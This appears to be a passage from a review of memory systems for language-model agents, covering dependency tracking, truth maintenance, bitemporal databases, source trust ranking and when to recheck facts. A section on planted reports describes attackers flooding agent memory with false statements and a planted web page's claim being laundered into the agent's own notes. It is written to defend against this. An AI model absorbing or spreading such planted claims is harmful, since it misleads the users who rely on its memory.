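| None (agent verifies everything) | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
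| Plain facts, discarding every verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The plain-fact memory is Tether without the links, so the links explain the drop from 61.9% to 0.3%. With Tether, the agent made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was as safe but required 32% more checks than Tether. Two existing memory systems, A-MEM and Graphiti, look fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects anyway.

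Tether depends on a model noticing the failure. One test used 24 real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked the agent to recheck the affected versions, the agent published 62% of the objects that depended on a vulnerable version if its memory held plain facts, and none if it used Tether. When the user mentioned an advisory only in passing, the agent published about two thirds of the vulnerable modules themselves with either memory. With Tether, it still published none of the objects that depended on them, but only because the store happened to list a newer version of each module. Without the rule about newer versions, it published 54% of those objects.

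### When the reasons arrive separately

In the main test, the user always states the dependencies in the same message that asks for verification. In real work, the two can come at different times. The release agent, for example, might learn in hour 1 that the team ships whatever is on main, and run the tests in hour 3. Wang and colleagues therefore built a 20-world version of the test in which some dependencies arrive in a session of their own.

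| When the user states the dependencies | Links recorded | Unsafe publication with Tether | Unsafe publication with plain facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the same session as the verification | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

The 22.1% figure is imprecise because it comes from few worlds, but the failures clearly result from missing links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when Tether had recorded the complete chain, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Supplying the true links reduced the average rate of publishing failing objects from 9.1% to 0.2%.

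The links go missing because the window also limits which records the model sees when it writes new ones. When the dependencies came first, the model recorded all 274 links whose supporting fact was among the records it saw, and none of the other 52. When the dependencies came later, the model had to add them to a verdict already in the store, and it added only 162 of 236 even with that verdict in view.

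For ordinary work, rates of 9.4% to 22.1% seem a better guide than 0.3%, and even those may be too low because the users in FALLOUT state every dependency outright. With split dependencies, A-MEM and Graphiti had rates of 2% to 3% and were safer than Tether because the agent checked nearly everything. Wang and colleagues therefore advise verifying everything if a single bad publication would be unacceptable.

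Model quality also matters. In the main test, 0.6% of the objects with a failed premise were unsafe publications when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote and used the memory. With the weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the figure was 30%. About half of those unsafe publications were due to missing links, and the rest to failures the model never recorded.

### Inferring the reasons, or judging afresh

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a system that tries to recover dependencies that nobody states. In the paper's example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so a review at 3 p.m. is possible and the agent plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. StateGraph collects pairs of statements that might be connected, using cues such as a shared task or the word "because". For each pair, a model judges whether the second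 statement would still hold if the first no longer did and everything else stayed the same. StateGraph uses the answer to label the dependency strict, weak or absent.

The researchers tested StateGraph on StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases they wrote themselves. The first step proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies, so the counterfactual question was never asked about the rest. The final set of links had an F1 score of 61.7%. StateGraph did better at identifying which conclusions a change invalidated, with an F1 of 79.5%, because a wrong link matters here only if it changes a conclusion's status. A reimplementation of CUPMem scored 64.3% on the same task, and StateGraph's advantage was larger in long chains. Without the counterfactual question, wrongful invalidation rose from 5.2% to 19.0%.

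These figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers ran no significance tests and no longer know how many runs each result includes. The same model also proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so it can repeat one mistake at every step. People find the task hard too, as annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (Cohen's kappa 0.56).

TRACE, by Xiong and colleagues, stores some links between memories and what they depend on. When an agent returns after an absence, TRACE first removes the memories that a recorded link marks as replaced or revoked. To find changes without such a link, a model scans what happened during the absence and proposes changes that might undermine each memory, and a second step judges each pair of change and memory. If the surviving memories don't cover the agent's open obligations, the runtime starts the agent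 afresh or blocks its return. In a test of returning agents with three different models, TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information. Restoring the whole memory let in all the invalid information, and starting afresh lost all the valid information.

This approach can catch failures that no recorded link would reveal, but the work grows with the number of changes. On a subset of the STALE scenarios with linked facts, TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% after short absences to 43.3% after long ones, while the tokens used per episode roughly doubled. CUPMem, which revises its memory as new information arrives, scored 80.6% on the same subset, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE therefore seems better suited to short absences than to a day-long run in a repository that changes often.

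### After a premise fails

Other systems assume that the dependencies are already available and focus on what to do with the affected conclusions. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets the dependencies from the benchmark's annotations. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) requires a complete graph of what each stored item came from. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent declares the sources of each record as it writes it.

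| System | Where the dependencies come from | What happens to a dependent conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | Extraction from session text | The agent sees "unknown" and checks again |
| StateGraph | Inference, with a counterfactual test | It becomes invalid if the link is strict and no other support remains, or uncertain if the link is weak |
| TRACE | Recorded links, plus a fresh judgment at each return | It stays out of the agent's context |
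| PACMI | Annotation | It ranks lower in searches but remains available for questions about the past |
| MemoRepair | A complete graph | It goes out of use at once and returns only after repair and validation |
| MemTX | The agent's declarations | It loses its standing, and an audit log lists any actions taken because of it |

PACMI has four grades of validity: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address becomes superseded, a claim it supported needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical only. PACMI answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, and the best alternative answered 90%. The test did not clearly show a benefit from passing a change on to the claims and decisions that depend on it. Without this step, errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had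 only six old memories and the context had room for five records, so the new evidence was usually in the model's context anyway. The test does support keeping old records, because a method that rewrote them in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

MemoRepair withdraws every affected item before repairing any of them, so no agent can use an outdated summary while the repair is under way. It then chooses which items to repair. Let xᵢ be 1 if it repairs item i and 0 if not, wᵢ the item's value, cᵢ the cost of repair, and λ the weight given to cost:

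> maximize Σᵢ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j

Six ordinary memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from assuming the graph is complete. It restored 91.1% to 94.3% as many items as attempting every possible repair did, using 57% to 76% of the resources. But even attempting every repair restored only 5.5% to 48.8% of the candidates, depending on the test. An agent would have to redo much of the remaining work or manage without it.

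A repair can also make the memory worse. Suppose the release agent's checklist wrongly gives main as commit 41, while its release notes correctly describe commit 42. If the agent edits the notes to match the checklist, the two agree and both are wrong. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, compared four rules for accepting such edits, using 130 proposals from DeepSeek Flash:

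- **Accept everything.** This introduced new errors in 13 cases.
- **Accept each edit that fits the values already accepted.** This introduced new errors in 5 cases.
- **Accept all the edits or none.** This introduced no new errors and improved the memory in 48 cases.
- **Accept an edit only if it and everything upstream of it pass their checks.** This introduced no new errors and improved the memory in 67 cases.

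The last rule looks best, although it blocked some correct edits by another model. It also needs a complete list of dependencies, which the researchers supplied. When a model had to build the list, it found 414 of 426 links. The missing links were all in one of the six test workspaces. Because of them, the first repair never reached two of that workspace's twelve items, which were left outdated.

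### What carries over from truth maintenance

The part that follows the links carries over almost unchanged. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate each message in a conversation into operations such as "observe" or "revise". A conventional program then applies these operations to a map of claims and their reasons. They prove that withdrawing a premise flags exactly the claims with a recorded path to it. A query takes less than a microsecond after 2,000 turns. Yiqi Wang is the lead author of the papers on Tether, StateGraph and PACMI and a coauthor of the one on MemTX, so a check from a separate group is useful.

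He and colleagues tested the program separately from the model that supplies its updates. When the benchmark provided structured updates, five models' accuracy on simple questions about changed facts rose from 0.46–0.95 to 0.94–0.98. When GPT-4o had to extract every update from raw text, the system still beat an ordinary search, but the proof no longer guaranteed that the map matched the conversation.

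MemTX has the same limit. A computer check of 5.5 million possible states of its protocol found no violation of the protocol's rules, but the paper warns that "a derivation never written down is never repaired". In one set of hard cases, an agent copied private text into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods the paper compares, including MemTX, failed every one of these cases with all five models. GPT-5.5 didn't declare where the text came from, so MemTX had no link to follow.

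The completeness of classical dependency records therefore does not carry over to language-model agents. A classical problem solver could report its reasons as it applied each rule, whereas a language model writes its conclusion in prose, and a later step has to work out what it depended on. A missing link produces no error, and the conclusion looks as well supported as any other. If the model misses each link independently with probability p, a chain of d links will be missing at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. With p at 10% and three links, that is about 27%.

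Most of the new systems also lack a feature of Doyle's system, which keeps a conclusion IN as long as any one of its justifications is valid. Tether requires every premise to hold, which suits a library that is sound only if all its parts are. This rule would suit the release less well, because passing tests on either commit could justify publishing, depending on which one the team ships. StateGraph does check for other support before it invalidates a conclusion, and its F1 score fell by 11.3 points without this step.

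The model will make some mistakes in recording dependencies, and missing links harmed Tether's safety more than surplus ones did. Deleting 10% of its links at random raised unsafe publication to 10.5%. Adding 20% more links at random left safety unchanged but raised the number of checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30. An agent that can easily rerun a test should therefore record a dependency when in doubt. This advice is weaker for a plan or judgment that no tool can verify again, because a surplus link could make the agent discard good work.

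## What do temporal databases contribute?

An agent needs to know when a fact held and when it learned of the fact, as well as which conclusions depend on it. An ordinary database loses this timing information when it overwrites an old value with a new one. A temporal database keeps both values and records two periods for each. Valid time is the period during which the fact held in the world, and transaction time is the period during which the fact was part of the database's current record.

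PGCon's *Temporal Databases* (2019), a set of conference slides, calls valid time the "history of the thing" and transaction time the "history of the database". Users can edit valid time, since they may learn more about the past, but nobody can edit transaction time, which the database fills in automatically. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, traces the distinction to a 1985 taxonomy by Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn. A first attempt to add the two times to SQL, the standard database language, began in 1995 and failed, but they entered the standard in 2011 as "application time" and "system time".

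### The release example with two kinds of time

Suppose the release agent rechecks the main branch in hour 7 and sees from the commit's date that a colleague added commit 42 in hour 5. The agent's store then has three rows. Each period includes its start but not its end, and ∞ means no end is on record.

| Row | Fact | Valid time | Transaction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Main is at commit 41 | [1, ∞) | [1, 7) |
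| 2 | Main is at commit 41 | [1, 5) | [7, ∞) |
| 3 | Main is at commit 42 | [5, ∞) | [7, ∞) |

The agent wrote row 1 in hour 1. In hour 7 it ended that row's transaction time and added the other two rows. To find out what the store held in hour s about hour t, the database looks for the row whose valid time contains t and whose transaction time contains s. In hour 8, the agent can ask:

- **What is true now?** Here t = 8 and s = 8, so the answer is commit 42 (row 3).
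- **What was true in hour 5?** Here t = 5 and s = 8, so the answer is again commit 42 (row 3).
- **What did the agent believe in hour 6 about hour 5?** Here t = 5 and s = 6, so the answer is commit 41 (row 1).

If the agent had published in hour 6, a reviewer could tell from the last two answers that it had unknowingly shipped an outdated commit. A store with only valid time would contain just rows 2 and 3, so the agent would appear to have known about commit 42 and ignored it.

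### A changed world or a wrong record

Commit 42 changed the world, but an agent may also find that its record was wrong from the start. Zhang (2026), in *TGMS*, describes a database for agents that has separate operations for the two cases:

- **Assert** records a new fact and cuts its period out of any overlapping belief about the same thing.
- **Retract** ends a fact's valid time. The fact was true until then.
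- **Correct** ends the transaction time of a wrong record and adds a replacement. The old record stays available as a past belief.

The move to commit 42 requires a retraction, because main was at commit 41 until hour 5. If main had already been at commit 42 in hour 1 and the agent had read the wrong branch, it would need a correction, which gives commit 42 a valid time of [1, ∞). If asked in hour 8 where main was in hour 3, the agent would answer 41 after the retraction and 42 after the correction. In belief revision theory, retraction corresponds to update and correction to revision.

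A correction can also cover part of a period. In Zhang's example, a link has weight 1 over [0, 100), and a correction changes the weight to 2 for [40, 60). The database ends the transaction time of the original row and writes three new rows, with weight 1 for [0, 40), 2 for [40, 60) and 1 for [60, 100). A query about time 50 now returns 2, but the same query against the database as it stood before the correction will always return 1.

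Zhang tested corrections with 13 questions about a messaging network, seven on what the database held before a correction and six on what it held afterward. Over three runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, TGMS answered 89.7% correctly and a similarity search answered 15.4%. Two systems that saw only the latest state answered none correctly. They had no access to the earlier values, but they also failed the questions about current ones, so missing history doesn't fully explain their results. Storing the history also doesn't guarantee that a model will query it properly. With the same data, a 32-billion-parameter model answered all 13 questions correctly, while a compressed 72-billion-parameter model answered 31%.

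### The trouble with "now"

In hour 6, the release agent's store contained only row 1. A query for the current commit would have returned 41, although main had been at 42 for an hour. The ∞ in row 1 means only that nobody has recorded an end, so the fact may no longer hold.

Databases handle a missing end date in different ways. According to Illuminated Computing's *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (2019), the standard requires both ends of a period to have a value, so an open-ended fact needs a stand-in end date. Zhang's stand-in is about 146,000 years away. Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, leave the end empty, and their queries treat an empty end as "still true". Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, treats a fact with no dates at all as always valid, because most text doesn't state any. With any of these defaults, as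 with Doyle's outlists, a belief stands until contrary information arrives.

A memory can instead lose confidence in a fact that nobody has confirmed lately. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value v in a set V. If no new evidence arrives for a time Δt, the probabilities drift toward equality:

> pₜ(v) = λ^Δt · p₀(v) + (1 − λ^Δt) / |V|

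Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the memory loses confidence. Suppose λ is 0.9 per hour and the release agent is 99% sure of commit 41 in hour 1, with "some other commit" as the only alternative. By hour 8 its confidence has fallen to about 73%. This drop can prompt the agent to look again, but somebody has to choose λ, and a bad choice would make the agent too confident or too doubtful.

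### How agent memories use the two times

Zep, a memory service for agents, is an early example of a system that uses ideas from temporal databases. Its engine, Graphiti, turns conversations into a graph of facts, each with a start and an end for both valid time and transaction time (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related old ones. If the model finds a contradiction and the valid times overlap, Zep ends the old fact's valid time when the new fact's begins, but keeps the old fact in the graph.

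On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, Zep gave the model about 1,600 tokens of text per question instead of the full 115,000.

| Questions | GPT-4o-mini, full history | GPT-4o-mini, Zep | GPT-4o, full history | GPT-4o, Zep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 55.4% | 63.8% | 60.2% | 71.2% |
| Reasoning about time | 36.5% | 54.1% | 45.1% | 62.4% |
| Facts that changed | 76.9% | 74.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |

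Zep helped much less with questions about changed facts than with reasoning about time, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on changed facts with Zep than without it. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not understand the dates well. Both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are old by now. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the timestamps, since Zep shortens the text the model reads too.

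*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it searches. But Zep prints each fact's dates next to it, which may be more useful than considering time during the search. In Rajah's system, adding these dates to the prompt raised accuracy on questions about time from 49.6% to 88.1%, with the same graph. Rajah's system scores 94.0% overall on LongMemEval, compared with Zep's 71.2%, but it uses a much newer model, so we can infer little about the two memory designs from the gap.

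Filtering the search by date can even make the results worse. On eight questions about time, Niksarli and Baheti found the answer five times with a plain search of current facts and three times with a search restricted to the right date, though eight questions are too few to settle the matter. Their system fetched the 100 most similar records from the whole history and then discarded those from other periods, which could push the right answer out of the top ten.

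### Similar sentences and merged facts

A memory system can end an old fact's validity period only if it detects that a new statement replaces that fact. Yadav, who develops a memory system called MemStrata, showed in June 2026 that text similarity is a poor way to detect this. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" are almost identical, while a rephrasing of the first sentence can look quite different. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, similarity to the original statement averaged 0.812 for contradictions and 0.800 for duplicates.

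MemStrata splits each statement into a subject, a relation and an object. A new statement replaces an old one if they have the same subject and relation but different objects. The table shows how often a small model gave an outdated answer when it had to answer every question.

| What changed | Similarity search | MemStrata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, such as function names | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 35% | 0% |
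| Library versions | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 35% | 0% |

An earlier version of MemStrata also merged nearly identical statements to save space, which lost details that later questions needed. Without merging, accuracy rose from 62% to 82% on unchanged facts about a project and from 13% to 30% on long dialogues. Keeping every statement without replacing any lowered accuracy on changed facts from 99% to 33%. Yadav concludes that a memory should keep distinct statements and retire only those that a newer one contradicts.

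The near-zero error rates depend on very tidy data. Each of the four tests has only 20 to 30 cases, and the old and new sentences are identical except for the changed value. MemStrata recognized about 97% of these replacements, but its extraction succeeded on only about 44% of a messier set, which Yadav excluded as flawed. The colleague's message "The payment fix is in" has no subject, relation or object that matches those in "main is at commit 41".

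### Which report should win?

When reports conflict, Zep and MemStrata accept the newer one. This works if reports are true and arrive in order, but a message sent today may describe yesterday's state, and a newer report may be mistaken or planted by an attacker.

Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, starts with a definition of contradiction. Two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and predicate (relation), different objects and overlapping valid times. Rows 1 and 3 of the release table contradict each other, but rows 2 and 3 don't, because one ends when the other begins. In Wang's example, a record lists Alice's medication as penicillin from March, and on April 15 someone enters amoxicillin. TOKI offers four rules for choosing between them:

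| Rule | Which record wins |
| --- | --- |
| Last writer wins | Amoxicillin, the later entry |
| Weigh the evidence | The entry with the higher confidence |
| Await confirmation | The one a clinician confirms |
| Follow a policy | The one that a rule written in advance selects |

Whichever rule applies, TOKI keeps the losing entry in a separate audit row. The example also shows a weakness in the definition, since Alice may be taking both drugs. Rajah's system avoids this problem because the people who set it up list which relations exclude each other.

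If a language model chooses between an old fact and a new one that conflicts with it, it may choose differently when it sees the same conflict again. If it picks the new fact with probability p each time, two independent decisions disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), or 18% when p is 0.9. TOKI logs the first decision and reuses it, which keeps the memory consistent but also preserves any wrong decision. Wang doesn't claim that TOKI improves answers, and a comparison with Mem0, Graphiti and Zep on 50 questions found no significant difference.

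*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) ranks sources by trust. It uses a language model to extract facts and fixed rules to determine which value is current.

| Source | Trust | Can it replace a current value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User message, tool result or code change | 3 | Yes |
| Document | 2 | Only if the value has trust 2 or lower |
| The agent's own message or tool call | 1 | No |

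Suppose a user mentions on day 1 that a service uses version 14 of the PostgreSQL database. On day 3 the agent reads a project document that lists version 12. LEDGER records the version 12 claim as disputed and never shows it to the model. On day 9 a migration log shows version 16, which replaces 14. On day 10, LEDGER returns 16 as the current version and 14 as the version on day 6.

In a simulated coding project, LEDGER correctly answered 62 of 67 questions where a less trusted source had contradicted the user, while the same model given the full history correctly answered 31. Across all questions, LEDGER scored 90.9% and the model with the full history scored 82.1%. On fresh test data, the scores were 88.2% and 83.3%. Islam and colleagues built their own trust ranking into the test, so these results show that LEDGER follows the ranking, not that the ranking is right. Under that ranking,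 a faulty tool result can override the user, but a correct new document can't override even something the user said long ago.

LEDGER also uses only a restricted form of two-dimensional time, because it gives each change the date of the message that reports it. The release agent learned in hour 7 about a change made in hour 5. LEDGER would record commit 42 as valid from hour 7 and give the wrong commit for hour 6, even when queried later.

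Planted reports are a harder problem. Some systems judge a statement's reliability by its wording, but Singh found that a false statement in confident language scored 0.96 out of 1. Nous therefore caps the score by source:

> trust = min(trust in the source, reliability of the wording)

An attacker who flooded the memory with false statements never succeeded against Nous but always succeeded against simple memories. However, the agent might copy a claim from a planted web page into its own notes, where it could be mistaken for the agent's own, more trusted finding. To prevent this, the system has to track where each claim originally came from, which Singh describes but has not built. LEDGER helps by giving the agent's own messages the lowest trust, but it would give a web page that arrives as a tool result the highest trust unless the runtime labels the page as a document.

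Ranking sources helps mainly when they conflict. Singh found that replacing Nous's weighted updates with "last writer wins", which keeps the most recent statement, did not lower accuracy on part of LoCoMo, a test built from ordinary conversations. On a test full of contradictory and unreliable statements, Nous scored 100 and "last writer wins" scored 67. An agent that reads strangers' emails faces conditions closer to those of the second test.

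### What timestamps can't do

These rules compare statements about the same thing, so they don't detect when a conclusion has lost its support. For example, the assistant published a library after someone revoked the key used to verify it. The revocation ends the valid time of "the key is valid". It doesn't contradict "the library passed verification", which has a different subject and relation, so that statement's valid time stays open. Zep's language model might detect the connection, but only if the search returns both facts together, and neither fact contains a reference to the other.

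Timestamps become useful here once the memory also records what the verdict depends on. If the verification ran in hour 3 and the key's valid time ended in hour 5, the agent should verify the library again. If a new key replaced the old one in hour 2 and the verification used the new key, the agent can keep the verdict.

TGMS can withdraw some conclusions without a record of the reasons behind them. When a correction changes the data for some period, the system sets aside every stored note about an overlapping period. This suits its notes, which each summarize a window of one or more weeks, although Zhang's main tests didn't cover the feature. A verdict with no end date overlaps every later period. If the rule were extended to all changes in an agent's memory, every such verdict would have to be set aside whenever anything failed. This is the same cautious policy that needed more checks than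 Tether.

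## How often should an agent check the world again?

An agent can tell a record's age from its timestamp, but it has to check again to know whether the record is still true. Each check takes time, costs money or uses up a step that could have advanced the task, so an agent with hundreds of beliefs can't recheck them all before every action. How often it should check a fact depends mainly on how fast the fact changes and how much harm an outdated belief would do. In recent experiments, agents often gained more from choosing the right facts to check than from checking more frequently.

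### A fact that changes at random

Suppose a fact changes at an average rate of λ times per hour, and a change is equally likely at any moment, whatever has happened so far. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance that the fact has changed t hours after the agent read it is:

> P(changed) = 1 − e^(−λt)

For a fact that changes once in 40 hours on average, λ is 0.025. After 8 hours, the chance that it has changed is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. An agent might accept that risk for one fact, but a plan usually rests on many. With 20 independent facts of this kind, the chance that none has changed is e^(−0.2 × 20) = e^(−4), about 2%. The chance that at least one has changed is therefore 98%. (This includes changes that someone has since undone, so the formula overstates the risk for a setting that people switch on and off.)

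If the agent rereads a fact every I hours, its copy will be correct for this share of the time on average, which researchers call its freshness:

> F = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

Rereading the same fact every 8 hours keeps the agent's copy correct 91% of the time. Rereading it every 40 hours, as often as it changes, keeps it correct only 63% of the time, because each change goes unnoticed until the next check. All 20 facts together change once every two hours, so the agent would have to reread all of them about every 26 minutes to keep the whole set correct 90% of the time.

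### When a check is worth its cost

Let L be the loss from acting on an outdated fact and c the cost of a check. If the check is reliable and the agent would act differently on learning of a change, checking pays when:

> (1 − e^(−λt)) × L > c

Suppose the main branch in the release example changes once every 40 hours on average, and a check takes the agent one minute. If the agent drafts the release notes from an outdated branch, it will lose ten minutes rewriting them. A check before drafting is therefore worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds 10%, which happens 4.2 hours after the last check. If the agent publishes a broken release, colleagues and customers might lose 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes. A check before publishing is therefore worthwhile once the chance exceeds 1 in 3,000, which happens after 48 seconds.

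The two steps therefore need different rules. For reversible work that takes little effort, such as the draft, the agent can check every few hours and redo whatever turns out to be wrong, as long as it doesn't build too much on the draft in the meantime. For an irreversible step, the agent should check immediately before it acts, however recently it last looked. Checking on a schedule isn't enough, because a check an hour after the step can't undo the damage.

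This rule can recommend too many checks when a fact has almost certainly changed. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, point out that the agent can then simply stop using the fact. If q is the probability that the fact is stale, ℓ the loss from using it when it is stale, and g the benefit the agent gives up by not using it when it still holds, then:

> value of checking = min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}

With ℓ = 90 and g = 10, the value peaks at 9 when q is 10%, and drops to 0.5 when q is 95%. The formula applies only if the agent can manage without the fact. The release agent has to know which commit it is publishing, so it must check even if it is sure that main has moved.

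### How a web crawler divides its visits

Search engines faced the same problem with millions of facts. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000), Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how a crawler (a program that revisits web pages to keep stored copies current) should divide a fixed number of visits among pages that change at different rates. They proved that visiting every page equally often always gives fresher copies on average than visiting each page in proportion to its rate of change. They also proved that the best division usually differs from both.

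A simplified example with two pages shows why. One page changes nine times a day, once in each ninth of the day, and the other changes once a day. The crawler can make only one visit. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a 1/2 chance that the page has already changed, in which case the new copy stays correct for the remaining half day. The expected gain is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a day. If it visits the fast page halfway through one of its intervals, the chance is the same but the new copy stays correct for only 1/18 of a day, so the expected gain is 1/36 of a day and the slow page is the better choice.

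Cho and Garcia-Molina also worked out how best to divide five daily visits among five pages. The last column of the table shows the freshness formula's result for each division.

| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average freshness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits in proportion to changes | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 31.7% |
| Equal visits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36.5% |
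| Best division | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 37.4% |

The crawler does best if it never revisits the page that changes fastest, because any copy would soon be wrong again. Visiting every page equally often works nearly as well and doesn't require knowing how fast each page changes. If the goal is instead to minimize how long copies have been out of date, the crawler should visit faster-changing pages slightly more often, from 0.84 visits a day for the slowest page to 1.09 for the fastest.

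An agent differs from this crawler in two ways. Its facts don't all matter equally, so it should more often check those that could cause the most harm if they were out of date. It also knows when it is about to use a fact, whereas a crawler can't predict when somebody will search for a page. The agent shouldn't try to maintain a stored copy of a fact that changes every few minutes, but it can read the fact when it needs it.

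### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that changes arrive at a steady, known rate and that facts change independently. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the first assumption by crawling about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for four months. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes fit a Poisson process well, but daily visits can't show whether a page changed several times within a few hours. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) says independent Poisson changes are still the most standard assumption.

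Rates of change can differ widely within a single source. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots, taken over 89 days, of the official registry of servers that offer tools to agents. The median rate of change was 1.47% of entries per day. After 30 days, only 11.9% of entries had changed, compared with the 36% or so expected if every entry had the same chance of changing each day. The most active 5% of entries produced 61% of all changes, and three quarters never changed. A Poisson process could still describe each entry if it used that entry's own rate instead of the average.

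**Rates of change are hard to learn.** Suppose the release agent watches main for 8 hours and sees no change. A branch that changes every 2.7 hours on average has a 5% chance of staying the same for that long, so 8 hours without a change is weak evidence that a branch changes slowly. Longer records help only to a point. Bharti found that entries whose description had changed before were 4.8 times as likely to change again. But rechecking the 5% of entries with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of later description changes among entries already in the registry, because few entries had changed before.

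Changes cluster in time. A colleague fixing a payment bug may add four commits in an hour and then none for two days. The average rate overstates the risk of a change on the quiet days and understates it during the burst. An agent that sees one new commit should therefore check again sooner than scheduled.

The 98% figure for 20 facts assumes that they change independently. If a single software update changes all 20 at once, the chance that any has changed is the same as for one fact, 18%. For most real plans, the chance is somewhere between the two. Shared causes can also reduce the number of checks needed, since one look at the latest commit can show whether any of 20 files has changed.

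### The age of an observation

When an agent doesn't know how fast a fact changes, it can at least track how old its reading is. Researchers on communication networks call this the age of information:

> Δ(t) = t − u(t)

The age of the agent's information at time t is t − u(t), where u(t) is when the source produced the newest reading the agent has. If the agent requests a reading every I minutes and each one takes d minutes to arrive, the age climbs from d to I + d, then drops back to d when the next reading arrives. The average age is I/2 + d. Asking more often can't reduce the age below d.

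The time since an agent last checked a fact is easy to compute, but it grows just as fast for a fact that never changes as for a stock price. Cho and Garcia-Molina's "age" stays at zero until the source changes, but an agent can't know its value without looking. Time since the last check is a weak guide on its own to what needs checking. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built an agent that ranks its beliefs by how much they matter to the task, whether the next action depends on them, how long ago it checked them and how unsure it is. When they removed the time since the last check, the share of beliefs that were correct at the end of a tool-use task fell by 2.6 percentage points. Removing importance to the task lowered the share by 15.9 points, and removing the link to the next action lowered it by 12.1.

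Models also need help tracking elapsed time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that a model sees only tokens, so the runtime has to supply timestamps. Even then, models may not use them well. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations in which an agent could answer the last question from an earlier tool result or call the tool again. The topics ranged from archives to stock markets, and people judged which response was better after different delays. On the 3,016 cases with a clear human preference, models without timestamps matched that preference about as often as random guessing (50%), and no model with timestamps scored above 65%. Special instructions barely helped most models, and further training was more promising. Newer models may do better, but a runtime can also compute the age of each reading and flag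 old ones.

### Choosing what to check

Song and Cai compared their ranking with checks at fixed intervals, using GPT-4o mini, an old model. Each check used one of the agent's limited steps. In the tool-use task, the agent ended with 43.1% of its beliefs correct with the ranking, against 31.3% with fixed intervals. The gap was smaller (34.1% against 30.3%) in tasks about locations and routes, where things could change without the agent's involvement.

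More accurate beliefs didn't always lead to more finished tasks. When the ranking ignored the model's reported uncertainty, 48.8% of beliefs were correct, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%, probably because checks used up steps the agent needed for the work. Relying on that uncertainty alone also worked poorly, since a model can be confident and wrong. In one comparison on the location tasks, an agent that checked whatever it was unsure about ended with fewer correct beliefs (35.2%) than one that never checked (38.7%).

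Wu and colleagues' system, ERRAND, decides whether a check is worth more than the step it replaces. It first uses what the agent learns from the work itself, such as whether a path is open when the agent takes it. ERRAND therefore saves separate checks for facts that the work rarely reveals. In a simulated world, a small model started with 26 notes that went out of date without notice. The table shows its success on the relevant steps when it could use at most 12 of every 100 steps for checks.

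| Policy | Success |
| --- | --- |
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Fixed schedule | 61.4% |
| Check doubtful facts at once | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

With no limit, ERRAND still used only 11.0% of steps for checks. The policy of checking at once used 70.7% and did worse than ERRAND did under the limit. In a second simulated world, a schedule based on preset rates fell from 68.3% to 46.7% when the real rates moved away from the presets, while ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. The simulated facts switched back and forth much as ERRAND's formulas assume, which probably favors it.

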